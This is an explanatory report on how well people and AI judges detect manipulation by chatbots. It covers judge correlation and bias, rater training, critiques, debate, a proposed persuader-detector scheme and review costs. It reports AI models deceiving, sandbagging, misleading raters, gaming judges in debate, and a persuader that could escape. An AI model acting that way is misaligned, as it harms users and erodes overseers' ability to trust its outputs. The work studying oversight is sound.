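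GPT-4o was also the judge. It read the plans and the replies, and gave a score from 0 to 10 for each of 15 manipulation strategies, including fabrication, fake authority, false urgency and emotional blackmail. The plans could reveal instructions that leave no trace in a reply's wording, such as those telling the bank chatbot to sell an expensive fund. This was easier than it would normally be because the models had been told to write out their strategies. In ordinary use, a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced the reply.

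The judge's instructions also encouraged it to find manipulation. It was told not to give zeros lightly, and it had to score even one needless sympathetic remark if the model had planned it. Two of the three highest-scoring strategies were "tactical deception", which includes hiding one's intentions, and "strategic sandbagging", which here means disguising a bias as neutrality. But the researchers had given every model a hidden goal and told it never to mention that goal, so some of both was almost unavoidable.

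One result suggests that the judge produced false positives. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence fell, but its score for sandbagging rose. They suggest the increase may reflect more cautious wording. If so, the judge mislabelled neutral wording as sandbagging.

To check the judge, 14 trained annotators scored 1,680 of the dialogues, with two people reading each one. The annotators' scoring habits differed greatly. Some annotators' total scores ranged from 0 to 120, while most of the judge's fell between 20 and 40, so the researchers rescaled the scores to give each annotator, and the judge, the same average and spread. The judge's rescaled scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the human scores, so they accounted for about 21% of the variation in the human scores.

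This correlation shows that the judge can roughly rank dialogues, since one this large across so many dialogues is very unlikely to be luck. Yue and colleagues consider it strong evidence that the judge is reliable. But a judge that doubled all its scores would have had the same correlation, so the correlation doesn't show how much manipulation there was. It also doesn't support blocking an individual reply because of its score. Google DeepMind's judge had a similar limitation, since it matched experts on clear examples but did far worse on borderline ones.

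### Checking a module against the people it might replace

Developers train ethics modules on human labels, test them against human labels, or both. The results can show that a module agrees with people, but not that it detects what people miss.

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 outputs are manipulative. The human labellers flag 50 of those 100 and no other outputs. A developer then tests two modules against these labels.

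| Module | Manipulative outputs flagged | Agreement with the labels | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labellers perfectly | 50 | 100% | 95% |
| Catches every manipulative output | 100 | 95% | 100% |

The better module scores lower because the 50 extra problems it catches look like false alarms. If the developer adjusted it to reduce these apparent false alarms, it would get worse. Similarly, some of SHIELD's 22 false alarms may have been real problems that the annotator missed. Any problem that both SHIELD and the annotator missed counts as a success.

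Constitutional AI reduces the need for human labels but still depends on human judgment. The model learned what "manipulative" means largely from text people wrote, and its developers judge for themselves whether it applies the principle against manipulation properly. If people rarely describe selective use of true facts as manipulation, a model that learned from their writing may not call it manipulation either.

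A module can still outperform an ordinary rater by imitating a better one. If its labels come from experts who spent an hour on each conversation and checked every claim, a module that reproduced most of their judgements would be much better than a crowd worker who spent two minutes. But nobody could use those labels to show that the module is better than the experts.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by introducing the fault themselves. They could secretly instruct some copies of a bank's chatbot to sell a particular fund, then test whether the module can pick out those copies' conversations. They would know the correct answers from their instructions, without anyone having to judge the transcripts. This would measure how well the module detects steering, but someone would still have to decide which of the steered replies were manipulative.

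### Do modules share each other's blind spots?

A module that is no better than a person can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two evaluators each miss 30% of faulty outputs. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same output only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they err on exactly the same outputs, they jointly miss 30%, and the second evaluator might as well not be there. In general, if each has a miss rate of m and their misses have a correlation of ρ,

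share that both miss = m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

Hossain and colleagues measured how strongly LLM judges' errors correlated on RewardBench. The table shows what these correlations would mean for two evaluators that each miss 30% of faults.

| Pair of judges | Error correlation | Faults that both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completely independent | 0 | 9% |
| A frontier model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 10% |
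| Two small open-weight models | 0.20 | 13% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 21% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 30% |

Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run. The correlations come from choosing between two answers, so they may differ for spotting manipulation. But on the safety pairs, the correlation among the three frontier models was even higher, at 0.60. By the formula for correlated raters, these three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones on both sets, so using models from three competing companies provides much less protection than it seems to.

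Adding weaker judges increased independence but didn't always improve accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open-weight ones that were right only about two thirds of the time. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On RewardBench, the mixed panel did slightly worse, at 91.5% compared with 93.3%.

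Kohli also found that the judges' errors overlapped heavily. On the main set of sentence pairs, nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with roughly 94% if they had erred independently. The best single judge did as well as the panel. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 examples, while fewer than one would be expected by chance. Methods that weight the judges by their estimated error rates, including Dawid and Skene's, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

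Better models don't solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

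The overlap extends to different kinds of judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with another type of automated grader and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all of one such grader's confident errors. Similar training, literal readings of the instructions or disagreement among the human raters could explain this, but the data weren't enough to separate these causes.

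Mistakes in the human labels can make shared errors look more common than they are. In the earlier example, two modules that each caught all 100 manipulative outputs would appear to share 50 errors, although both were always right. Hossain and colleagues tested for this effect by randomly changing up to 10% of the labels in their main set of ten judges. The average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226, so random mistakes matter little. But people don't miss manipulation at random, so their mistakes could distort the correlation much more.

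### Do judges favour their own model family?

An ethics module built from the same model as the chatbot may also overrate the chatbot's answers. Kim and colleagues found that when they used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. Shared errors are enough to produce this effect. A judge that has learned a falsehood will mark it as correct when another model repeats it, and related models are more likely to have learned the same falsehood.

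Judges may also favour writing that resembles their own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open-weight families compare answers written by all four. To separate bias from answer quality, they compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the others. Text was more predictable to judges from the same family, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

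In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Even Qwen did this, although its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

Other research suggests that self-preference is often small. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge is likely to be unsure about a question it got wrong, and may then choose its own answer by chance. They compared how often judges preferred their own wrong answers with how often the same judges preferred other models' wrong answers to the same questions. In this comparison, most, but not all, of the self-preference reported in four earlier studies disappeared.

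Results for safety are also mixed. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference among the judges it studied. Using a module from a different family would still be sensible, but the correlated errors of GPT, Claude and Grok suggest that this would solve only part of the problem.

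### Speed, coverage and consistency

Even a mediocre module finds far more faults than people who read only a small sample. In the earlier example, a 1% sample of 100,000 outputs contained only about five of the 500 manipulative ones. A module with SHIELD's error rates would catch about 297 if it checked all 100,000. It would also raise around 5,050 false alarms, so it would work better for choosing which outputs people read than for blocking outputs automatically.

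A module can also check each reply before the user sees it. Ben-Zion and colleagues warn that this adds a delay, and that people may switch off the safeguard if it noticeably slows the conversation.

Modules don't get tired or bored, but their judgments can be inconsistent. Awuni and colleagues showed AI judges each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. In 55.4% of cases the judge chose a different winner the second time, usually because it favoured whichever answer came first. These were fairly old models, and developers can reduce the problem by showing both orders, as the researchers did, but this much inconsistency would probably be unacceptable in a human evaluator.

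Consistency is also harmful when the module is wrong. A module that can't detect the selective use of facts will pass it for every user, whereas a careless rater misses different outputs on different days. If the developer also trains the chatbot on the module's approval, the chatbot will learn to produce more of the outputs that the module wrongly passes.

### Whose ethics does a module encode?

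Suppose a companion chatbot tells a user, "Your mother is alone this weekend. A good son would call her." Some people would see this as an ordinary reminder of a family duty, and others as a guilt trip. A mixed panel of raters would disagree, and the developer could at least see that. A module that gives only a verdict would apply one view to every user and leave no record of the other.

In every design, this view comes from people. In Arkin's governor it comes from the laws of war and whoever translates them into code, in Delphi mostly from American crowd workers, and in constitutional AI from the people who choose the principles. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that the team that defined SHIELD's five problems was mostly male and European, with backgrounds in psychiatry and neuroscience. They also say that society hasn't agreed on what boundaries an AI companion should respect, and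 recommend involving people of different ages and cultures, including users of these companions.

Some researchers have tried to build cultural differences into the module itself. *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* (2025) describes one component, DIKE, that sets ethical constraints and another, ERIS, that challenges them and interprets them in their cultural context. For example, DIKE might forbid pressure through guilt, and ERIS might check whether a reminder about a lonely mother counts as pressure in the user's culture. An earlier paper on DIKE, *Integrating Emotional and Linguistic Models for Ethical Compliance in Large Language Models* (2024), acknowledges that adapting it fairly to local standards would need extensive validation. The developer would also have to decide which culture's standards apply to a user who grew up in one country and lives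 in another, or who disagrees with the standards of both.

Human raters have values too, and theirs are often harder to inspect than a module's written principles, which anyone can read if the developer publishes them. Nobody can read the private standard by which a crowd worker passed the parrot reply. Ben-Zion and colleagues published SHIELD's instructions, so a critic can see how it defines manipulative engagement and propose a better definition. But a company whose income depends on keeping users talking has little reason to adopt a strict definition, and little reason to publish its definition if it is lenient.

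## What helps people evaluate better?

Developers can choose and train raters more carefully, show them more of what happened, or give them help from an AI. Each remedy needs its own test, because one that raises sensitivity may also raise the false alarm rate, and one that helps raters catch factual errors may not help them detect manipulation.

### Testing and training raters

A developer can measure a rater's sensitivity by planting outputs with a known fault in the rater's ordinary work. For example, the developer could add "only two rooms left" to a hotel chatbot's reply when forty rooms are free. If a rater flags 35 of 50 such replies, their sensitivity to this fault is about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 83%. Planting is necessary because ordinary work rarely includes enough manipulative outputs to measure this, and nobody knows which outputs those are.

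For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The planted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to find, than ChatGPT's own bugs that raters had already caught. A rater's score on planted faults can therefore differ from their sensitivity to faults in ordinary work.

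The difference could be larger for manipulation, because developers can plant only the kinds of manipulation they think of. The raters in the earlier example flagged most guilt trips but missed most outputs that steered people with selected facts. They would score well on a test that contained only guilt trips.

Selecting raters without an answer key is possible but risky. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a study of debates between AI models, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) trained 30 people and kept 21, chosen by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, not by how often they were right. If most candidates found guilt trips charming, this method could reject the one person who recognized the manipulation.

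Practice seems to help with fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked sentences written by Google's Gemini. The workers were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, after more practice. The less accurate workers may have dropped out between the rounds, so practice may not explain the whole improvement.

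Training people to spot manipulation might just make them more suspicious. Suppose they catch 70% of manipulative outputs after training, up from 50%, but also wrongly flag 30% of non-manipulative outputs, up from 10%. If 0.5% of all outputs are manipulative, the share of their flags that are correct falls from 2.5% to 1.2%. A test of the training therefore has to include plenty of non-manipulative outputs, including some that are friendly or frightening for good reason.

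### Experts and whole conversations

Experienced evaluators can still miss faults, even though they know things that crowd workers don't. OpenAI's contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, yet they caught far fewer planted bugs than the AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Expertise is less certain to help with misread emotion, because the three experts who rated replies about mental health applied very different standards.

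Sometimes raters need more information rather than more expertise. In the reading test that Khan and colleagues used, people who saw only a question and two possible answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 89% for people in an earlier study who could read the story. The two groups were different people, but most of the gap surely came from being able to read the story.

Seeing the whole conversation should similarly help raters catch contradictions between messages, misread emotion and pressure that builds up slowly. They still won't see a chatbot's hidden instructions, and a rater with 200 messages to read may skim past the one that matters. A developer could measure the benefit by spreading a guilt trip over ten messages and comparing how often raters notice it when they see all ten and when they see only the last.

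### Judging advice after its consequences

People who rate advice as soon as they get it have to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. If a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, she will be happy with the conversation until she gets the television home. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it helps to rate advice after seeing its consequences.

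Researchers trained small chatbots to advise people about shopping, restaurants and university courses. The chatbot could see the features of every product, but the customer had to ask about them. During training, a larger language model played the customer and compared 10,000 pairs of conversations for each subject. In one version, the model judged the conversations as soon as it had decided what to buy. In the other, it first saw a simulation of whether the purchase met its needs. The chatbot's sales talk didn't affect the simulated outcome, so raising false hopes wouldn't help it do better in the comparisons.

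Training on immediate ratings made the simulated customers more satisfied, but their decisions got worse. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the finished chatbots in ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per chatbot in each. Participants decided what to buy and rated the conversation. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers then chose whether to keep the product.

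The researchers scored each decision as 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying €500 when the cheapest suitable television cost €400 would score 0.8.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
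|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of decisions | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only first ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

Of the tests here, this one is the closest to manipulation, because the first chatbot learned to deceive people about products. But the ratings used in training came from a language model, so the study doesn't show how well real people's delayed ratings would work. The consequences were also unusually clear. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but someone whose chatbot discouraged them from seeing friends may never connect their loneliness with its advice.

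People who judge later can also miss manipulation that turns out well, such as a false claim of "only two rooms left" that leads someone to book a hotel they love. Participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing more about the products, so they could still have given a high second rating to a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

### Written critiques

An AI critic reads an answer and points out possible faults for a person to check. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, attached its comments to quotations from the answer. OpenAI trained it on contractors' ratings of critiques. Most of the critiques were of programs with planted bugs, which made them easier to judge because the contractors knew what the bugs were.

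McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

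This suggests that the critic found errors people had missed, but the 24% figure exaggerates the benefit of reading critiques. It applies only to answers in which the critic had already reported a problem, so they were probably worse than average. Some reviewers may also have believed a critique that was wrong.

The critic invented bugs, but contractors who started from its comments and edited or deleted them reported fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than the critic did alone. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone but no more complete than the critic's, so people mainly contributed by removing its mistakes. A critic could similarly quote "your tutor will be so disappointed" and point out that the tutor is a cartoon, but these tests didn't measure whether critiques help people recognise undeserved guilt.

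### Dividing the work between people and AI

Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. It checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid results that gave the most common verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found. The higher accuracy would mean about 167 wrong verdicts, compared with about 236 for the AI alone.

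Some of the last improvement may have come from practice, because the people who saw the evidence worked later and could have taken part before. In a fairer comparison, separate groups received different kinds of help over the same period. The results below are for the sentences that the AI was unsure about.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
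|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

Only the search results and quotations together significantly improved accuracy overall. The full explanation helped most when it was right, but it misled people when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant.

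Even that benefit disappeared after more practice, when people did about as well without the evidence as with it. Seeing the AI's full explanation along with its verdict and confidence then made them less accurate. A developer who tested an assistant only on new raters could end up making experienced raters less accurate.

Jain's method helps with unsupported claims because the AI's confidence tends to be low on the ones it gets wrong. It would help less with manipulative outputs that the AI passes with high confidence, since people would never see them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argues that researchers should design evaluations for particular uses, just as doctors test a drug for a specific illness and dose. A team that works well for checking facts could still be bad at judging a companion chatbot.

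### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope each model will expose the other's false claims, so the judge can follow arguments they couldn't have thought of themselves.

Irving and Askell (2019) argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that whether debate between models helps human judges depends partly on human psychology, so it has to be tested on people. In their example, two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Bali, the other objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that the express service takes only two weeks. A judge who can check these claims may reach a better decision than they would alone, but a judge who accepts anything that confirms their prejudices might reward whichever model appeals most to them.

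Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify a good judge's strengths and a bad judge's weaknesses, though they present this as an intuition. Language models weren't yet good enough for these debates, so the two proposed having people play the models' parts. Researchers could then study how people judge debates before the technology was ready, and they would need social scientists to design the experiments.

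By 2024, Khan and colleagues could use AI models as the debaters. The debaters had read a short story that the judges hadn't. Each argued for one of two answers to a question about it, and a separate tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after hearing from a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Being able to question the debaters made no difference to judges' accuracy.

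More recent studies have used harder topics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five experiments on scientific and technological developments that most of the public know little about.

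| Study | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% / 88% | 60% / 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% / 70.1% | 61.4% / 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% / 57.6% | 51.3% / 48.8% |

For Khan and colleagues, the first figure in each pair comes from people who saw only the question and the two answers.

Debate did better than a single adviser in all three studies, but the benefit was much larger when the debaters had a story that the judge hadn't read. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who judged debates started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended less than eight points above it, so part of their improvement may have been a return to chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't statistically significant.

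Debate does not always help people evaluate better. Jain and colleagues showed raters two AI explanations arguing for opposite verdicts, and these raters did no better than raters without AI help. The debate had less to add because it lasted a single round and the raters could already search the web. Carro and colleagues describe earlier studies in which short debates didn't help people, and recent training in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger.

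Debate looks most promising for unsupported claims, because one model can show the judge evidence against the other's claims. It might also help when a model presents facts selectively. For example, an opponent of the bank's chatbot could mention the cheaper fund, and the judge could check. It is harder to see what an opponent could quote to show that a user has no reason to feel guilty.

### Learning from models trained to manipulate

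The tests of critiques, human-AI teams and debate concerned coding errors, factual claims or general answer quality. Liang's shoppers faced deception, but nobody asked them to identify it. Tom Davidson's *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) makes a proposal aimed directly at manipulation.

Researchers would first train a "persuader" to convince people of statements that the researchers know to be true or false, and reward it for succeeding by any method. An "analyser" would then study the conversations and describe the persuader's techniques clearly enough for people to recognise them. The researchers would teach these techniques to human evaluators and to simpler "detector" models, which could flag them in ordinary conversations. The persuader would keep training against people helped by a detector until it stopped finding new techniques. Researchers would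 repeat the process for each new generation of AI.

Including true statements lets researchers see which techniques convince people more often when a claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a sad story about another customer convinces 50% of people when the claim is true and 48% when it is false. Davidson calls such a technique symmetric, and being convinced by it is almost no evidence that the claim is true. If a worked calculation convinces 50% of people when the claim is true and only 15% when it is false, developers could reward models for using calculations instead of sad stories.

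The proposal also starts from what changes people's minds, not from a list of suspicious phrases. A model trained on whether it changes people's minds might rely on charm or well-chosen facts, which the cues in the Gemini experiments didn't cover.

Davidson acknowledges that detectors would miss some kinds of manipulation, such as undermining a group by never mentioning anything good about it. Measuring a model's average tone toward different groups might reveal this. People may be unable to understand some manipulation techniques, and a model may use methods in real conversations that it never used in the tests. Davidson doubts that the approach would work for AI far more intelligent than people.

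Building the persuader is also dangerous. It could escape, so Davidson wants researchers to keep it in a secure environment and never release it. Its techniques could also leak before anyone had a defence against them. The experiments raise an ethical problem too, because they would be most realistic if participants didn't expect deception. Testing harmless claims about history would reduce the risk to participants, but Davidson warns that these tests might miss techniques that work only in the settings where people use AI.

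### Can an assistant mislead the evaluator?

The main objection to AI assistance is that an assistant that can correct evaluators can also mislead them. Rahman and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence. The table shows how often people answered correctly after talking to a single adviser.

| | Person was right at first | Person was wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 89.6% | 74.7% |
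| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 49.3% | 18.9% |

A correct adviser persuaded about three quarters of the people who had been wrong. An incorrect adviser persuaded a smaller share of those who had been right, about half, but that is still far too many.

In this experiment, the adviser was wrong about half the time by design, and most real assistants should do better. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would answer correctly in about 79% of cases, compared with 61% before its advice. An adviser that was right more than about 52% of the time would help on average.

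An assistant can help raters on average and still be wrong about the outputs that matter most. If it can't recognize when a chatbot manipulates people by selecting facts, perhaps because both are built from the same model, it may reassure raters about exactly those outputs. An assistant that deliberately hid manipulation could also earn raters' trust by giving honest advice about everything else.

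Debate makes judges less likely to be misled by giving them a second opinion. In Rahman's study, people with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. The judges in that comparison were AI models, so people may respond differently.

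The evidence on whether truth has an advantage in debate is mixed. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, but sometimes gave more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for the other side. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right. They don't know whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive. Davidson worries that very persuasive debaters on both sides could manipulate the judge.

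An assistant that shows people evidence and lets them decide seems safer than one that tells them what to think, at least for checking facts. But it can still mislead them by choosing which evidence to show. Developers can check for this by planting faulty outputs that the assistant has approved. If raters catch 70% of those faults when working alone and only 40% after reading the assistant's comments, the assistant is making them worse at finding the faults it misses, even if it helps them find others.

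## What does human evaluation cost?

Most ways of improving human evaluation take more of people's time. Reading a whole conversation takes longer than reading its last message, and looking up the claims takes longer still. The basic cost of a review is

cost = outputs reviewed × raters per output × hours per judgement × hourly pay

At $20 an hour, three raters who each spend three minutes on an output cost $3 in total. If they each spend 15 minutes reading the whole conversation, the total is $15.

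### The price of a judgement

GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters for Google's AI products, paid the raters it hired directly about $28 to $32 an hour in 2025. Raters hired through other agencies got $18 to $22. These figures come from workers' accounts summarised by Particle News. The workers also complained that timers allowed about five minutes per task. At that pace, one judgement costs between $1.50 and $2.67 in pay.

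Developers also pay for more than the raters' wages. Perrigo (2023) reported in a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, that OpenAI paid the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 per hour of labelling in Kenya in 2021 and 2022. The workers took home $1.32 to $2 of that. Sama said that its rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

Experts cost more per hour and often take longer. The contractors who looked for bugs in ChatGPT's programs spent about 50 minutes on each program. At an assumed $100 an hour, a review of that length would cost about $83.

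The price of an automated judgement depends on how much text the judge reads and writes. Suppose an LLM judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200, and its provider charges $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. The judgement costs 0.3 cents, while a human rater who spends three minutes on it at $20 an hour costs $1. These token prices are invented, and real ones can change quickly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of two of its cheaper models by 20% to 80%, according to Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users* (2026).

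### Showing that a fault is rare

Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of a new model's outputs are manipulative. If the true rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs include no manipulative ones is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a perfect evaluator reads n outputs and finds no faults, the developer can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator has to read about 30,000 outputs without finding a fault.

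An imperfect evaluator has to read more, because some of the outputs it passes may be faulty. With sensitivity s, the number becomes

n ≈ 3 / (s·p)

A panel with 60% sensitivity therefore needs to rate 50,000 outputs. If three raters spend three minutes each on every output, testing one version of the model for one fault takes 7,500 hours and costs $150,000 at $20 an hour. At $30 an hour and five minutes per judgement, which is closer to what GlobalLogic's direct hires described, the same test would cost $375,000.

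The panel will also flag some sound outputs, and someone has to re-examine every flag before the developer can say that the test found no faults. If the panel wrongly flags 0.7% of sound outputs, there will be about 350 flags to check. Expert review at $83 per flag would add roughly $29,000. The experts could also wrongly dismiss a real fault, which would lower the sensitivity of the whole process to below 60%.

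A good model can easily fail a test of this size. Suppose its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit. On average, the 50,000 outputs will contain 2.5 manipulative ones and the panel will catch 1.5 of them, so the chance that it catches none is only 22%. A test that allows one confirmed fault would need about 79,000 outputs. The developer would have to choose this larger test in advance, because adding outputs only after a failure gives bad models a second chance to pass.

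Most of the $150,000 is spent confirming that a model is as good as the developer hopes, because the panel can detect a bad model much sooner. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is manipulative, the panel has a 95% chance of finding at least one within the first 5,000 outputs, after a tenth of the work.

The calculation also depends on knowing the panel's sensitivity. If the 60% figure comes from 50 planted faults, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. A cautious developer would use the lower end and review 65,000 outputs. If the panel catches only 6% of outputs that steer people by selecting facts, the developer would have to review 500,000 outputs, at a cost of $1.5 million, to show that such outputs are rarer than 1 in 10,000.

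Raters can check the same outputs for several faults, which saves reading time but makes each fault easier to miss. This seems to have happened with the crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

### How much of ChatGPT's output could people review?

By September 2026, more than a billion people used ChatGPT every week, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted about 2.6 billion messages a day on consumer accounts in June 2025. By August 2025, daily messages across all accounts, including business accounts, had passed 3 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*.

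The current total is probably higher. In July 2025, 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that rate, a billion users would send about 3.7 billion a day. Each user may also be sending more now, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than when they joined.

The table uses the older figure of 3 billion and assumes one reply per message. It also assumes that three raters review each reply for three minutes, earn $20 an hour and work eight-hour days.

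| Share of one day's replies | Replies reviewed | Raters needed to finish in a day | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 60,000 | 50,000 | About 940 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | About 5,600 | $900,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 30 million | About 560,000 | $90 million |
| All | 3 billion | About 56 million | $9 billion |

An LLM judge at 0.3 cents per judgement could evaluate every reply for $9 million a day, which is still over $3 billion a year. A developer would have good reason to use a cheaper classifier for most replies and the judge only for those that look suspicious.

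Rating a tiny share of replies can be enough to measure how common a fault is. A random sample of 50,000 replies gives almost the same precision whether it is drawn from 3 million or 3 billion, because precision depends mainly on sample size. But measuring a fault doesn't protect users whose replies aren't sampled. If 1 in 10,000 of 3 billion daily replies were manipulative, users would receive 300,000 manipulative replies a day, and raters would see about five of them in a sample of 50,000.

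A sample that is large enough overall can also contain too few of the conversations that matter most. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of consumer messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. That is about 50 million messages a day, but a random sample of 50,000 would include only about 950. If a panel with 60% sensitivity found no manipulation in those 950, the developer could conclude only that the rate in such conversations was below about 1 in 190. The developer could deliberately sample more of these conversations, but then more strangers would read about people's private lives.

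### Waiting, and losing good answers

Fifty raters working eight-hour days would need almost four weeks to complete the 7,500 hours. A review before launch delays the release. If the review happens after launch and users receive 300,000 manipulative replies a day, they will have received about 7.5 million by the time it ends. A team of 500 could finish in two working days, but the developer would have to find, train and test ten times as many people.

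Blocking replies automatically is much faster, but each false alarm deprives a user of a good answer. The evaluator from the opening example raised about 14 false alarms for every manipulative output it caught. Blocking every reply it flags is therefore worthwhile only if one manipulative reply does more harm than the loss of about 14 good ones. That might be true if the manipulative replies could keep someone in a crisis from calling a doctor, but it is much less likely if they only promote a language course.

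A filter's false alarms block more acceptable replies as use grows. At ChatGPT's scale, a 5% false alarm rate would block about 150 million acceptable replies a day, and even the 0.38% increase in refusals that Anthropic reported for its improved filter would block about 11 million. A filter might also block more acceptable replies to people who use African American English if it was trained on labels from raters who tend to find that dialect offensive.

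### Reading private conversations

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and arguments with their partners. A rater who reads such a conversation may recognise the user or repeat what they read, and the user may be upset to learn that anyone read it. Removing names helps, but other details can still identify the user. For example, a teacher who describes an affair with the head of the only school on a small island can be identified without being named.

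Privacy conflicts most directly with detecting manipulation. If software removed every personal detail from a month of conversations with a companion chatbot, a rater might be unable to tell that the chatbot was using the user's loneliness to keep them talking.

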